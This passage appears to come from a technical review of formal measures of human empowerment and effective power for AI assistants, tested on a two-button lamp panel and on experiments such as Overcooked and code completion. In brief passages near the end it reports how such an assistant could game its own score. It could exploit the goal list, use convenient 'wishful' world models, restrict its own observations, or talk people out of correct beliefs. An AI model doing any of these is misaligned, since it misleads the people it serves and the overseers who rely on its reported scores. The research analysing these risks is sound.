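|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, believed straight | 1 | 1 | 1 | Always |
| Dead, believed straight | 1 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Straight, believed dead | 0 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Crossed, believed straight | 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |

Goal revelation gives the right result for both the dead panel and the distrusted panel, while one or the other kind of empowerment gives the wrong result for each. It fails on the crossed panel because an observer who knows the wiring can work out the person's goal from the lamp that lit, even though it is the wrong lamp.

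Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a noisy version in which a person has two possible goals and an interface that achieves whichever one they pursue with probability 0.9. Otherwise the attempt ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. The observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The outcome removes all of it with probability 0.9 and none of it with probability 0.1, so goal revelation is 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 bits. If the interface swaps the two goals' outcomes and the person acts as before, pursuing one goal produces the other's outcome with probability 0.9 and the failure with probability 0.1. The observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the probability of attaining each goal falls from 0.9 to 0.

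The proof covers any number of equally likely goals and any reshuffling of which outcomes belong to which goal. A reshuffle changes neither the overall mix of events nor the average uncertainty within the distributions, because the same distributions go into both averages. Mutual information is the uncertainty of the overall mix minus that average uncertainty, so it stays the same. Attainment can change, however. A goal whose outcomes stayed in place keeps its old probability of being attained, while one whose outcomes moved drops to zero, provided that pursuing one goal never achieved another by accident. For example, if someone has swapped two of the three lamps on a panel, a person with the old wiring in mind gets what they want only one time in three, even though the outcomes still reveal all 1.58 bits about what they want.

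So no formula based on goal revelation, or on anything else that a reshuffle leaves unchanged, can guarantee even a minimal chance of success. But if people attain their goals reliably, the outcomes must reveal those goals. In the noisy example, an attainment of 0.9 for both goals guarantees at least 0.53 bits of goal revelation. After the swap, the guaranteed amount is zero, while the actual amount is still 0.9 bits.

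Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present this as a result about rewired interfaces, and they assume that everyone sees the full state. It applies to mistaken beliefs because the person's way of acting stays fixed when the wiring changes, as it would if they hadn't noticed the change. A person who learned of the swap would press the other button and return to 0.9 attainment, and goal revelation would again not change.

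Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, note that randomly rearranging a keyboard's keys preserves the information a keypress carries about the character, since each key still produces exactly one character. They wanted to train interfaces without knowing what the user was trying to do, so they needed a score that would be higher for a familiar keyboard than for a scrambled one. They assumed that an unintuitive interface confuses people and makes their commands noisier, so they added a second term to the score, the information that flows from the state of the environment to the user's command. The sum is the mutual information between the command and the resulting change of state.

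Reddy and colleagues tested the score on 540,000 examples of people using keyboard and eye-gaze interfaces to type, control simulated robots and play video games. Its average rank correlation with success at the task was 0.43, and people did best with the highest-scoring interface in each of the five domains. This is decent evidence that confusion shows in behaviour. The score is less useful for detecting a confident mistake. Someone who is sure that the crossed panel is straight makes the same first press, with no extra noise, as someone whose panel really is straight. The score could distinguish them only later, if wrong lamps made the mistaken person hesitate or try things at random.

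### An analogy from coding theory

Communications engineers have a related problem, in which a receiver decodes a signal as if its incorrect model of the line were correct. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues, 2020) surveys research on this problem. The mismatch capacity is the highest rate at which messages still get through reliably. It can be lower than the ordinary capacity, but never higher.

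When a channel has two inputs and two outputs, messages can get through at its full capacity as long as the receiver is right about which output each input favours, even if the receiver misjudges how noisy the channel is. If the receiver has the outputs backwards, the rate is zero.

In the panel example, a receiver sees only the lamps and uses the person's model of the wiring to work out which buttons somebody pressed. If the person is 90% sure that the wiring is straight, the rate is 1 bit per press when it is straight and 0 when it is crossed, whereas belief-state empowerment is 0.53 bits in both cases. The rate is also 0 for the dead panel and the distrusted panel. On these small cases, mismatch capacity behaves as one would want true empowerment to behave.

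Scarlett and colleagues also discuss a line that either copies every bit or flips every bit, without the receiver knowing which. No fixed rule that scores one symbol at a time works in both cases. A universal decoder, which picks the message with the strongest statistical connection to the whole received sequence, achieves the full 1 bit per use. It treats copying and flipping alike, just as empowerment treats straight and crossed wiring alike. This does no harm here because the sender can use a code that never includes both a message and its flipped version.

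This is only an analogy, since the mistaken party on the real panel is the person pressing the buttons, while in coding theory it is the receiver. Mismatch capacity also describes long runs of signals and lets the sender choose the best code for the actual line, which may require knowing both the line and the receiver's mistake. Scarlett and colleagues suggest that the rate of a code designed for the wrong model may be more meaningful when nobody knows the true line. Mismatch capacity is also hard to calculate. According to *Mismatch Capacity under Stochastic Decoding* (2026), it still has no general formula based on a single use of the channel, as ordinary capacity does, apart from a few cases such as two inputs and two outputs. Nobody could therefore simply substitute it into an empowerment calculation for anything much larger than the lamp panel.

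## How can one measure what people would achieve by acting on their beliefs?

Neither subjective nor objective empowerment can detect the mistake of someone who is sure that the crossed panel is straight. A third approach uses the person's own model to work out what they would do, then a better model to work out what would happen as a result. It also requires a goal, because a lamp can be wrong only relative to a goal.

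### The robber and the safe

Logicians have an all-or-nothing version of this approach. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, ask when someone with incomplete information can bring something about. Their example is a robber in a bank vault. The right code opens the safe, and a wrong one shuts the vault door with the robber inside. The banker changes the code from time to time.

The rule "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001", and so on, would open the safe every time, but the robber can't follow it, because the vault looks the same whatever the code is. Alternating-time Temporal Logic, a formal language for describing what agents can bring about, still implies that the robber can open the safe, because it allows any rule that assigns an action to each state. Adding a symbol for knowledge doesn't help, because it then follows that the robber also "knows"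 this.

The usual remedy is to allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two states that the agent can't tell apart. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) writes this as σ(q) = σ(q′) whenever q ~ q′, where σ is the strategy and q ~ q′ means the agent can't tell q from q′.

Requiring a uniform strategy is still too weak. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. "Type 23087 whatever happens" is a uniform strategy, and it opens the safe. The robber even knows that some strategy of this kind works, since one of the codes must be right, but doesn't know which. Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore require constructive knowledge, which means that a single strategy succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. They took the idea from constructivist mathematics, where one proves that something exists by producing it.

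Philosophers call the robber's knowledge *de dicto* (knowing that some plan works) and the banker's *de re* (knowing, of a particular plan, that it works). *Beyond knowing that* (2016) writes the first as K∃ and the second as ∃K, where K means "knows" and ∃ means "there is". In a wartime example from *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019), the British know from an intelligence report that some strategy would save a convoy, but not what the strategy is. The paper doesn't count this knowledge as having the power to save the convoy.

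A person at the lamp panel who can't see the switch and has only one press is in the same position as the robber. Under each wiring, some button lights the left lamp, but no single button lights it under both. With two presses, the reactive rule from the earlier example (find out the wiring, then light the left lamp) passes the test, because it depends only on what the person can see and works under either wiring.

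Jamroga and Ågotnes also describe a company that hires consultants to plan its production. It is enough that the consultants can identify a good plan and its staff can carry it out. An assistant that can see the switch is like the consultants, since it knows a plan that the person could follow once told.

This logic is too coarse to measure options. A robber who is 99% sure of the code fails the test, just like one who has no idea. The logic also deals with knowledge rather than belief, because the true state is always among those the agent considers possible. It therefore cannot represent someone who is certain that the crossed panel is straight.

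### What the person expects and what they get

Effective power replaces the yes-or-no answer with probabilities. Heitzig and Potham introduced it in their 2025 paper as "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power. A goal here is a set of states, such as all those in which the left lamp is lit. For each goal on a list of possible goals, the assistant works out what the person would do if they had it and how likely they would be to succeed, without trying to guess which goal they actually have.

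1. Work out how good each action looks to the person. For goal g and action a, this is

   Qᵐ(s, g, a) = E_μ [ min E( U(s′, g) + γ Vᵐ(s′, g) ) ]

U is 1 if the next state s′ attains the goal and 0 otherwise, γ is a discount for delay, and Vᵐ is the value the person expects from then on. E_μ averages over what the person believes other people will do. The minimum is over everything the assistant might do without breaking a commitment.
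2. With probability ν, the person follows a habit. Otherwise they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQᵐ), where β measures how careful they are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a high β they nearly always take the action that looks best to them. Averaging Qᵐ over this behaviour gives Vᵐ, the person's own estimate of their chances.
3. The assistant works out what the behaviour from step 2 would lead to, replacing the person's expectations with its own predictions of other people and its own actual plans. The result is Vᵉ, the assistant's estimate of the person's chances.
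4. Adding up over the goals gives effective power = log₂ Σ Vᵉ(s, g)^ζ, where ζ is greater than 1.

If the person can attain any of k goals with certainty, the sum is k and effective power is log₂ k bits. Someone with k distinguishable outcomes also has an empowerment of log₂ k bits.

One of Heitzig and Potham's examples resembles the lamp panel. A robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two unlabelled buttons. The robot has privately decided which button means which task, so as far as the person knows, either button could lead to either task. The worst permitted response to each button is the wrong task, so Qᵐ is zero for both and the person picks one at random. Vᵐ is therefore 0, but Vᵉ is ½, because a random press is right half the time. With ζ = 2, effective power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. If the robot had labelled the buttons and committed to following the labels, a careful person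 would have one bit.

Vᵐ and Vᵉ can also differ because people misjudge one another. In another of their examples, two people with one goal each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4, and if both defect, with probability 1/6. If only one defects, the defector always succeeds and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. Suppose each wrongly expects the other to defect. Cooperating then looks better (1/3 against 1/6), so both cooperate. Each expected a 1/3 chance of success but gets 3/4, so a false belief can increase effective power, which depends on actual results.

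The equations represent a fairly narrow set of beliefs. The person has beliefs about other people's behaviour, and these can be wrong. Instead of having beliefs about the assistant's behaviour, the person assumes it will do the worst its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham write that this assumption is "not for realism" but to give the assistant a reason to make commitments. Steps 1 and 3 use the same transition probabilities, so the person always knows how the world works. Representing someone who is mistaken about this would require separate transition probabilities for step 1.

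### Adding a hidden state

In a supplement, Heitzig and Potham extend the equations to partially observable settings, noting that there are several possible ways to do this. The person acts on a memory, the sequence of everything they have observed so far. Bayes' rule combines some initial belief with this memory to give probabilities for the hidden states. Qᵐ, the behaviour and Vᵉ become functions of the memory, so two people in the same state can have different effective power because they have seen different things.

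The extension handles uncertainty about the switch. If a person gives "straight" a probability of 0.9 and presses accordingly, Vᵉ is 0.9 for each lamp. The extension handles mistaken beliefs less well, because Vᵉ averages over the person's own belief about the hidden state. If the person starts out certain that the switch is straight when it is crossed, Vᵉ is still 1 for both lamps, and the person's effective power is still 1 bit. Averaging over the assistant's belief instead, and using the person's belief only to determine the press, would correct the result.

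The supplement also makes the assistant's reward more sensitive to ignorance. Let X be the sum over goals, before taking the logarithm. For one person, and with the simplest parameters, the assistant's penalty in a given state is the average of 1/X over the memories the person might have there. Suppose the person is equally likely to have seen the switch (X = 2) or not (X = ½). The penalty is then 1.25. If X were 1.25 in both cases, which is the same average X, the penalty would be only 0.8.

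### Capability and individual power

Heitzig and Potham rebuilt the measure in August 2026 and simplified the part that deals with beliefs. They no longer derive the person's behaviour. They take as given a description of what the person would do in each state for each goal, and define the person's capability to attain goal g from state s as follows:

- C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s.
- C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended without g.
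- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ times the average of C(s′, g) over the next states s′, given how the person would act if they wanted g.

C is the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay. Individual power combines the capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The description of a person's behaviour can now reflect any kind of mistake. If they have the wiring backwards, the description has them pressing the wrong button. If they have never thought of pressing both buttons, it gives that action a probability of zero. If they can't see the switch, it has to be the same for both switch positions, which is the logicians' uniformity condition again. The drawback is that the formulas no longer include beliefs, so somebody has to work out separately what a person with given beliefs would do.

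Most of the formula for I follows from a list of axioms. One is that the ranking of situations must not change when a common delay shrinks all capabilities by the same factor, which leads to raising C to a power. Another, which requires the logarithm, is that power adds up across independent situations, so two separate lamp panels give twice the bits of one.

ζ must be greater than 1 because of an axiom Heitzig and Potham call reliability preference, under which power must increase if some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. In their example, a choice between two certain outcomes should count for more than a choice between two coin tosses. Each toss has two possible results, so the tosses offer four goals with a probability of ½ each. With ζ = 1, both sums are 2 and both situations have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes still have 1 bit, but the sum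 for the coin tosses is 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives zero bits.

The axiom is stronger than the illustration because it also implies that a person with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 for two goals has more power than one with 0.5 for each, even if neither person can influence the result.

To choose a value for ζ, Heitzig and Potham consider k goals, exactly one of which will come about. If the person decides which, I is log₂ k. If the same goal comes about whatever anyone does, I is 0, which they interpret as neither the person nor nature having any power. If chance decides, with equal odds, I is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They argue that I should be as far below zero when nature has all the power as it is above zero when the person does, which is true only for ζ = 2. They present this symmetry as a natural choice, not as something the axioms require.

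### Scoring the lamp panel

Suppose the person must press one of the two buttons, ζ = 2, and there is no discount. The goals are "left lamp", "right lamp" and "neither lamp". On a working panel, the person cannot achieve the third goal, so it adds nothing to the sum.

| Situation | Chance of the left lamp, if wanted | Chance of the right lamp, if wanted | Chance of neither, if wanted | Sum of squares | Individual power |
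|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring known | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Belief that is right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.70 bits |
| Coin-flip belief | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| Dead panel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Crossed, believed straight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

The crossed panel finally gets a different score from the straight one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who use the same formula, also find that individual power falls without limit when every goal leads to the wrong outcome. The score is infinitely negative only if the person never presses a button they didn't intend. Someone who does so about 5% of the time would score roughly 0.86 bits on the straight panel and −7.8 bits on the crossed one.

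The measure also handles the case in which a truthful glimpse of the switch lowered a person's empowerment. The glimpse took them from 90% sure of the wrong wiring to 50/50, so they went from always pressing the wrong button to pressing it half the time. Someone who knows the wiring would calculate that the person's individual power rises from −∞ to −1 bit.

A score of zero is equivalent to one guaranteed goal, and a negative score to less than one, so −1 bit is equivalent to half a guaranteed goal. The dead panel scores higher even though the person with the coin-flip belief gets the lamp they want half the time. The average chance across the three goals is 1/3 in both cases, and with ζ = 1 both panels would score zero. The difference comes entirely from the reliability preference, because darkness is certain on the dead panel and nothing is certain on the other. Anyone who wants light would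 choose the other panel, but the formula gives darkness the same weight as either lamp.

The ranking therefore depends on having "neither lamp" on the list. Without it, the dead panel would have no attainable goals and would score −∞. The ranking also depends on the goals covering only what happens after the press. The general theory in the 2026 paper requires every state to belong to some goal, including the person's current state, so one goal is always already attained and individual power can't be negative. If "neither lamp" also covers the moment before the press, the coin-flip belief scores log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 bits and the dead panel still scores zero, which reverses their order. Heitzig and Potham set aside the requirement that every state belong to a goal when they compare their measure with empowerment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop it altogether.

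The 0.70 bits in the table also depend on what the assistant knows. The figure is correct for an assistant that can't see the switch but knows that beliefs like this one are right nine times in ten. An assistant that can see the switch would calculate either 1 bit or −∞ for a fully careful person.

Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single move by a fully rational person with each outcome as a goal, individual power at ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment. For higher ζ, it is at least the maximum of I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A), which is empowerment with a penalty for unpredictability. On the panel with the loose contact, that maximum is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 bits, and individual power is 0.70.

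The two measures can rank situations differently even when the person has no false beliefs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random one-move environments, each with 50 states, in which the person knew the odds and always took the best action. When they ranked the states by empowerment and by a bound that rises with individual power, the rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

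### The list of goals

Calculating effective power requires a list of possible goals, though not the person's actual goal, and the choice of goals can change the score a great deal. Adding "some lamp lights" to the list for the working panel raises the score of the person with the coin-flip belief from −1 bit to 0.58 bits, because this goal is always attained. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper suggests excluding such overlapping goals by having each course of events fulfil exactly one goal.

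We still have to decide how finely to divide the goals. Suppose each lamp glows in one of four shades, chosen at random. If every combination of lamp and shade is a separate goal, there are eight goals. A person who knows the wiring perfectly can achieve each with probability ¼, so they score log₂(8 × 1/16) = −1 bit. If they could also choose the shade, they would score 3 bits on the same eight goals, even if nobody cares about the shade.

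Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poor list can distort the measure, and that some goals come in many more variations than others. In response, they suggest that an assistant could derive the list from a language model. Training such a model takes statistical data about what people in general want, not data about the individual. They also suggest making every possible state a goal, so that no separate list is needed. This removes one opportunity for manipulation, but the score then depends on how the world model divides up states, as in the example of the shades. They had rejected single states as goals for this reason in their 2025 paper, writing that the resulting set would "not behave well under world model refinements".

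Goals can also concern a whole course of events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the examples of eating an apple after finishing the coffee and never entering a certain room. They extend the definition of capability to cover such goals, which makes the list of goals more realistic but much longer. They warn that an assistant maximising individual power could exploit the choice of list, a problem they leave to a companion paper.

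### The model of behaviour

To compute C, the assistant has to predict what the person would do to pursue each goal on the list, including goals the person has never had. Records of past behaviour aren't enough for this, because they only cover goals people were pursuing at the time.

The score is sensitive to these predictions. Under the 2025 equations without any habits, a person who knows that the panel is straight presses the correct button for their goal 95% of the time if β is 3, and scores 0.86 bits. If β is 1, they do so 73% of the time and score 0.10 bits, and if β is 0 they score −1 bit. The assumption about carefulness, β, can thus move the score across nearly the whole range between the coin-flip belief and full knowledge.

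Ignorance and carelessness can also produce the same score. Someone who knows the wiring but slips one time in ten scores 0.70 bits, and so does someone whose belief about the wiring is right nine times in ten. Telling them the actual wiring would help only the second person.

Even with every parameter fixed, the 2025 equations can have more than one solution. In an example from the supplement, a person can either stay in a rewarding state or leave it for good. If they expect to leave by mistake before long, staying looks less valuable, which makes them more likely to leave. For one value of β, staying probabilities of 0.52, 0.59 and 0.72 all satisfy the equations. Heitzig and Potham compare the lowest to a self-fulfilling prophecy. They conjectured that starting from a simpler problem and changing it gradually could single out a principal solution, but found that this example casts doubt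 on the method. Multiple solutions arise only in worlds where people can return to earlier states.

They answer the general objection partly by describing the 2025 model as a simple one meant to give the assistant the right incentives, such as offering menus that aren't too long, rather than to be realistic. They also suggest estimating β from observations of the person. In 2026 they moved a model of this kind into an appendix as one example, so that a better one can replace it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold for the modelled person and apply to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. They propose refining the model through interaction and bounding its error.

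### Relying on the assistant's model

The "better model" in the definition is whatever model the assistant has. If the assistant relies on an outdated diagram that shows the panel as crossed, and the person correctly believes that it is straight, the assistant will compute a capability of zero for someone who gets the right lamp every time. The formula doesn't distinguish this person from someone who really is mistaken.

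Errors that overstate a person's power are harder to notice. An assistant that wrongly assumes the person has read the label on the panel will credit them with 1 bit when they are still guessing. Heitzig and Potham worry in both papers that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models. They expect such "wishful thinking" to affect the model of human behaviour in particular. An assistant with such a model could record a rise in people's power without having changed anything for them.

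The safeguards they propose include having the assistant maximise only softly, choosing better-looking actions more often but not always, because model errors will make some actions falsely look empowering. They also call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders search for failures in the whole system, including the world model and the list of goals. Neither paper reports such a test.

Another proposal is to penalize any gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the assistant predicts. The penalty is meant to discourage the assistant from lying and encourage it to share its predictions. In the example of the two people who each expected the other to defect, the assistant would incur the penalty if it left them with that false belief. But the penalty measures disagreement with the assistant rather than inaccuracy, so an assistant whose predictions are wrong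 has a reason to talk people out of correct beliefs.

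## Whose model have working systems and experiments used?

Researchers have been building assistants that raise a person's empowerment since at least 2020. In the three main studies, the assistant took the effects of the person's actions from a simulator, recordings of past interaction, or a language model's predictions of text. None of the three has a variable for what the person believes. Beliefs can still affect the results by changing what people do, but the assistant cannot tell that somebody has misunderstood the situation. Some research on human players comes closer to using the person's own model.

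### Heavy blocks and a lunar lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, rewarded an assistant for meeting general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and for raising the person's empowerment, as the assistant estimated it. A weight set the balance between the two goals.

In their first experiment, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which cell the person wanted to reach. It estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different final positions of the person and the blocks. The person reached the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average.

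Du and colleagues compared this with an assistant that inferred the goal from the person's moves. With two candidate goals, one of them correct, it also succeeded every time and needed only 2.57 steps. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal wasn't among the candidates, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence.

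The assistant assumed the person could step into any free neighbouring cell, which was true in the simulator. The simulated person headed for the goal and had no beliefs that could be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can help without knowing the goal, but it doesn't test what happens when a person fails to notice the gap the assistant has opened.

In the second experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override the player's inputs but couldn't see the flags. Computing empowerment would have taken too long, so Du and colleagues used a substitute. From each state, they simulated ten random sequences of control inputs and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. After 25 practice rounds, each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with this measure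 as a bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the first copilot and 17% with the second.

The physics again came from the simulator. The players had real beliefs about the controls, but nobody measured those beliefs, so the result can't show whether the copilot helped by making the lander easier to control, easier to understand, or both. Players rated their control higher with the empowerment copilot (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of survey questions. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

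The substitute also leaves out part of what empowerment measures. If the lamps on the panel light at random no matter what anyone presses, the outcomes vary just as much as on a working panel, so a score based only on variation would be the same for both panels. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their version assumes equal noise in every state.

One of their simulated pilots resembles a person with an option error. It steered left and right towards the landing site but never used the main engine. It landed 10.8% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 2.8% with the ordinary one. The copilot's bonus was calculated from random inputs, which would normally include the main engine, so it probably counted manoeuvres that this pilot would never try. The copilot still helped because it could fire the engine itself.

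### Learning from what the person does

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the simulated sequences with a quantity learned from experience:

I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s)

Here aᴴ is the person's current action, s is the current state, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. Neural networks estimate this quantity by learning which later states tend to follow which actions. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this quantity over time.

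The formula uses the person's actual way of acting instead of taking a maximum over p(a), which is why later papers call it effective empowerment. (Heitzig and Potham's effective power is a different quantity that requires a list of goals.) Someone who presses the left button nine times in ten therefore scores 0.47 bits on the lamp panel again, so the score depends on habit, which channel capacity was meant to prevent.

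Using actual behaviour has an advantage when people are mistaken. Someone who thinks a working panel is dead, and so never presses anything, scores zero, which seems right. But like goal revelation, the measure still gives 1 bit to someone who is sure the crossed panel is straight and presses each button half the time.

Myers and colleagues prove that, with a long enough horizon, the square root of the total is at most a constant times the average reward the person obtains. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over the states, that every state is reachable, and that the person is more likely to choose an action the more reward it actually brings. Someone who has the wiring backwards violates the last assumption, so the proof does not cover them.

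The main test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The human cook was a program that imitated human play. The scores are rewards from the game:

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues' assistant | Assistant that infers rewards | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
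| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the other cook put an onion in a pot, then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. This is a sensible way to make someone's actions matter, and it doesn't require a model of what they know.

In these experiments, the person and the assistant share one state and have no separate observations, so the model cannot represent an ingredient that only the assistant can see. Myers and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to test cases where the human's state is only partly observable. They also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might do so to raise its score. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* applies effective empowerment to a bystander and finds that helping one person can reduce the bystander's influence, because the bystander's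 different actions come to lead to the same state.

### Completing the predictable part of a program

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a person types. Their rule determines how long each suggestion in the training data should be. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and keeps the longest continuation for which

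−log₂ π̂(continuation | text so far) < η

Here π̂ is the probability that a language model assigns to the continuation, and η is a threshold. Suppose that the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.6. The first three have a joint probability of 0.94, and all four have 0.56. With η = 0.32, a continuation must have a probability above about 0.80, so the training example stops after the third token. From such examples, the assistant learns to write the obvious part and leave the next decision to the programmer.

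The connection with empowerment is indirect. The mutual information between the person's next token and the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about that token, so if the token is easy to predict, the person loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give the person much influence, because a programmer who is guessing can be as hard to predict as one making an important design choice.

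The language model was given only the code written so far, not the programming problem. Its probabilities describe how such text usually continues, not what the programmer thinks the code does. The "human" text in the training set was also written by a language model, Gemma-3-27B, as attempts at 4,138 competition problems, and Ellis and colleagues didn't remove the failed attempts.

They then tested the trained assistants on 554 other problems, with Gemma as the programmer. When the assistant was Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller language model, trained with the new method, the simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems. It solved 7.0% when the same model was trained to suggest the next 20 tokens, and 6.4% when the model was untrained. The lead was smaller with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Qwen3-8B as the assistant. That programmer solved 21.8% with the new method and 19.8% with an untrained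 assistant limited to ten tokens, a gap of about one standard error.

The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. The detailed results with Gemma as the programmer show average gains of about 110% and 117% over the two fixed-length baselines. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure.

The user study had 18 participants. Each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was trained with the new rule and the other was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens. For this study η was 4, so a continuation in the training data needed a probability of only about 6%. The results were:

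- 78% of participants said they would enjoy using the new assistant more (p = 0.015), and 61% found its suggestions more relevant, which was not statistically significant.
- They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the other assistant.
- They later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, against 12.9.
- The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, against 333 suggestions averaging 82 characters.

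These figures imply that each person accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the new assistant and 21 from the other. People may have liked the new assistant because it left the important choices to them, or because it interrupted less. Comparing it with an assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions, chosen at random, would help separate the two explanations.

The study measured people's preferences and what they did with the suggestions, but not whether they understood the code they accepted. Someone who accepts a plausible line with a bug in it has a false belief about their own program. If they never notice, the line counts as accepted and not deleted, which makes the assistant look better. A belief-relative measure would have to count that mistake against the assistant. Heitzig and Potham's measures can at least represent it, in the description of how the person would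 act.

### What players of Little Alchemy could expect

Psychologists have studied whether people seek empowerment for themselves. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements in pairs to make new ones, up to a total of 720. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The game gives no points, so players decide what is worth making.

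Brändle and colleagues count an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help make. "Human" leads to 83 others and "alien" to only one. This is a count of options, like the number of cells an agent can reach on a grid, rather than a channel capacity.

A player who hasn't seen the full list of recipes can only guess at these numbers. To approximate such guesses, Brändle and colleagues represented each element's name by a list of 300 numbers, taken from a language model trained on a large body of English text. One neural network used them to predict whether two elements would combine, and a second predicted the result. The expected empowerment of a combination is then

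P(it works) × Σ P(result) × (number of elements the result is predicted to lead to)

If a combination had a 0.5 chance of working and would then give "human" with probability 0.8 or "alien" with probability 0.2, its value based on the true counts would be 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1) = 33.3.

Brändle and colleagues trained both networks on parts of the game's real recipe list and used their predictions only for combinations left out of training. The resulting values correlated at 0.83 with the true ones. The expectation for a given combination is the same for every player, whatever they know, and doesn't change as they play. It estimates what someone with good general knowledge would expect. Brändle and colleagues report that it matched people's intuitions in a separate check, but it can't represent an individual player's mistakes.

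To test the model, they compared each combination that a player chose with a random one that the player could have tried. Expected empowerment predicted the choices with a regression coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for rarely used elements. A preference for recently used elements was a much stronger predictor, at 1.76, partly because the interface left failed elements on the screen. When the regression included recency, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.40.

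A simpler explanation is that players just want combinations that work, since a combination that fails can't lead to anything. In one analysis, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with failures. In another, they included the predicted chance of success as a separate factor. Empowerment still helped predict choices, but with coefficients of only 0.06 to 0.13. They used different versions of the empowerment values in these tests, so the coefficients aren't directly comparable with 0.38, but they suggest that a good part of the original effect was a preference for combinations likely to work.

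The most informative experiment for belief-relative measures kept players' options the same but removed the cues that let them use what they already knew. Brändle and colleagues made two versions of an earlier Little Alchemy game with identical recipes, one with ordinary names and pictures and the other with scrambled pictures and made-up names such as "Vode" and "Phrime". Empowerment predicted the choices of the 97 people who played the ordinary version, with a coefficient of 0.30, but not those of the 98 who played the scrambled version (−0.05). Players of the scrambled version also gave up sooner, after 159 attempts on average instead of 466, and found 28 elements instead of 89.

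Objective empowerment was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. Players could pursue options only when they could recognise them. But players in both versions earned ten cents for each new element, which gave them an outside reason to make useful ones. Scrambling the names also prevented players from guessing which combinations would work, so the comparison doesn't separate a desire for options from a desire for success.

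### Empowerment from a player's own experience

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, calculated empowerment separately for each player. Twenty-six children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a goal or score. For every situation a player had been in, the researchers counted what had followed each action and used those counts as the probabilities in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. They treated an action the player had never tried as equally likely to lead to any outcome. They call the total over all situations the player's "experienced empowerment".

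On the lamp panel, this method gives about 0.32 bits to someone who has pressed the left button once and seen the left lamp light. If they then press the right button and the right lamp lights, they score the full 1 bit. No other study described here comes as close to computing empowerment from an individual's own model, but the method uses a person's record of experience rather than their beliefs. Someone who understands both possible wirings would know what both buttons do after the first press, yet would still score only about 0.32 bits. The record can also overstate control. If the lamps light at random, a person who presses each button once has an even chance of seeing two different lamps light, which would also score 1 bit.

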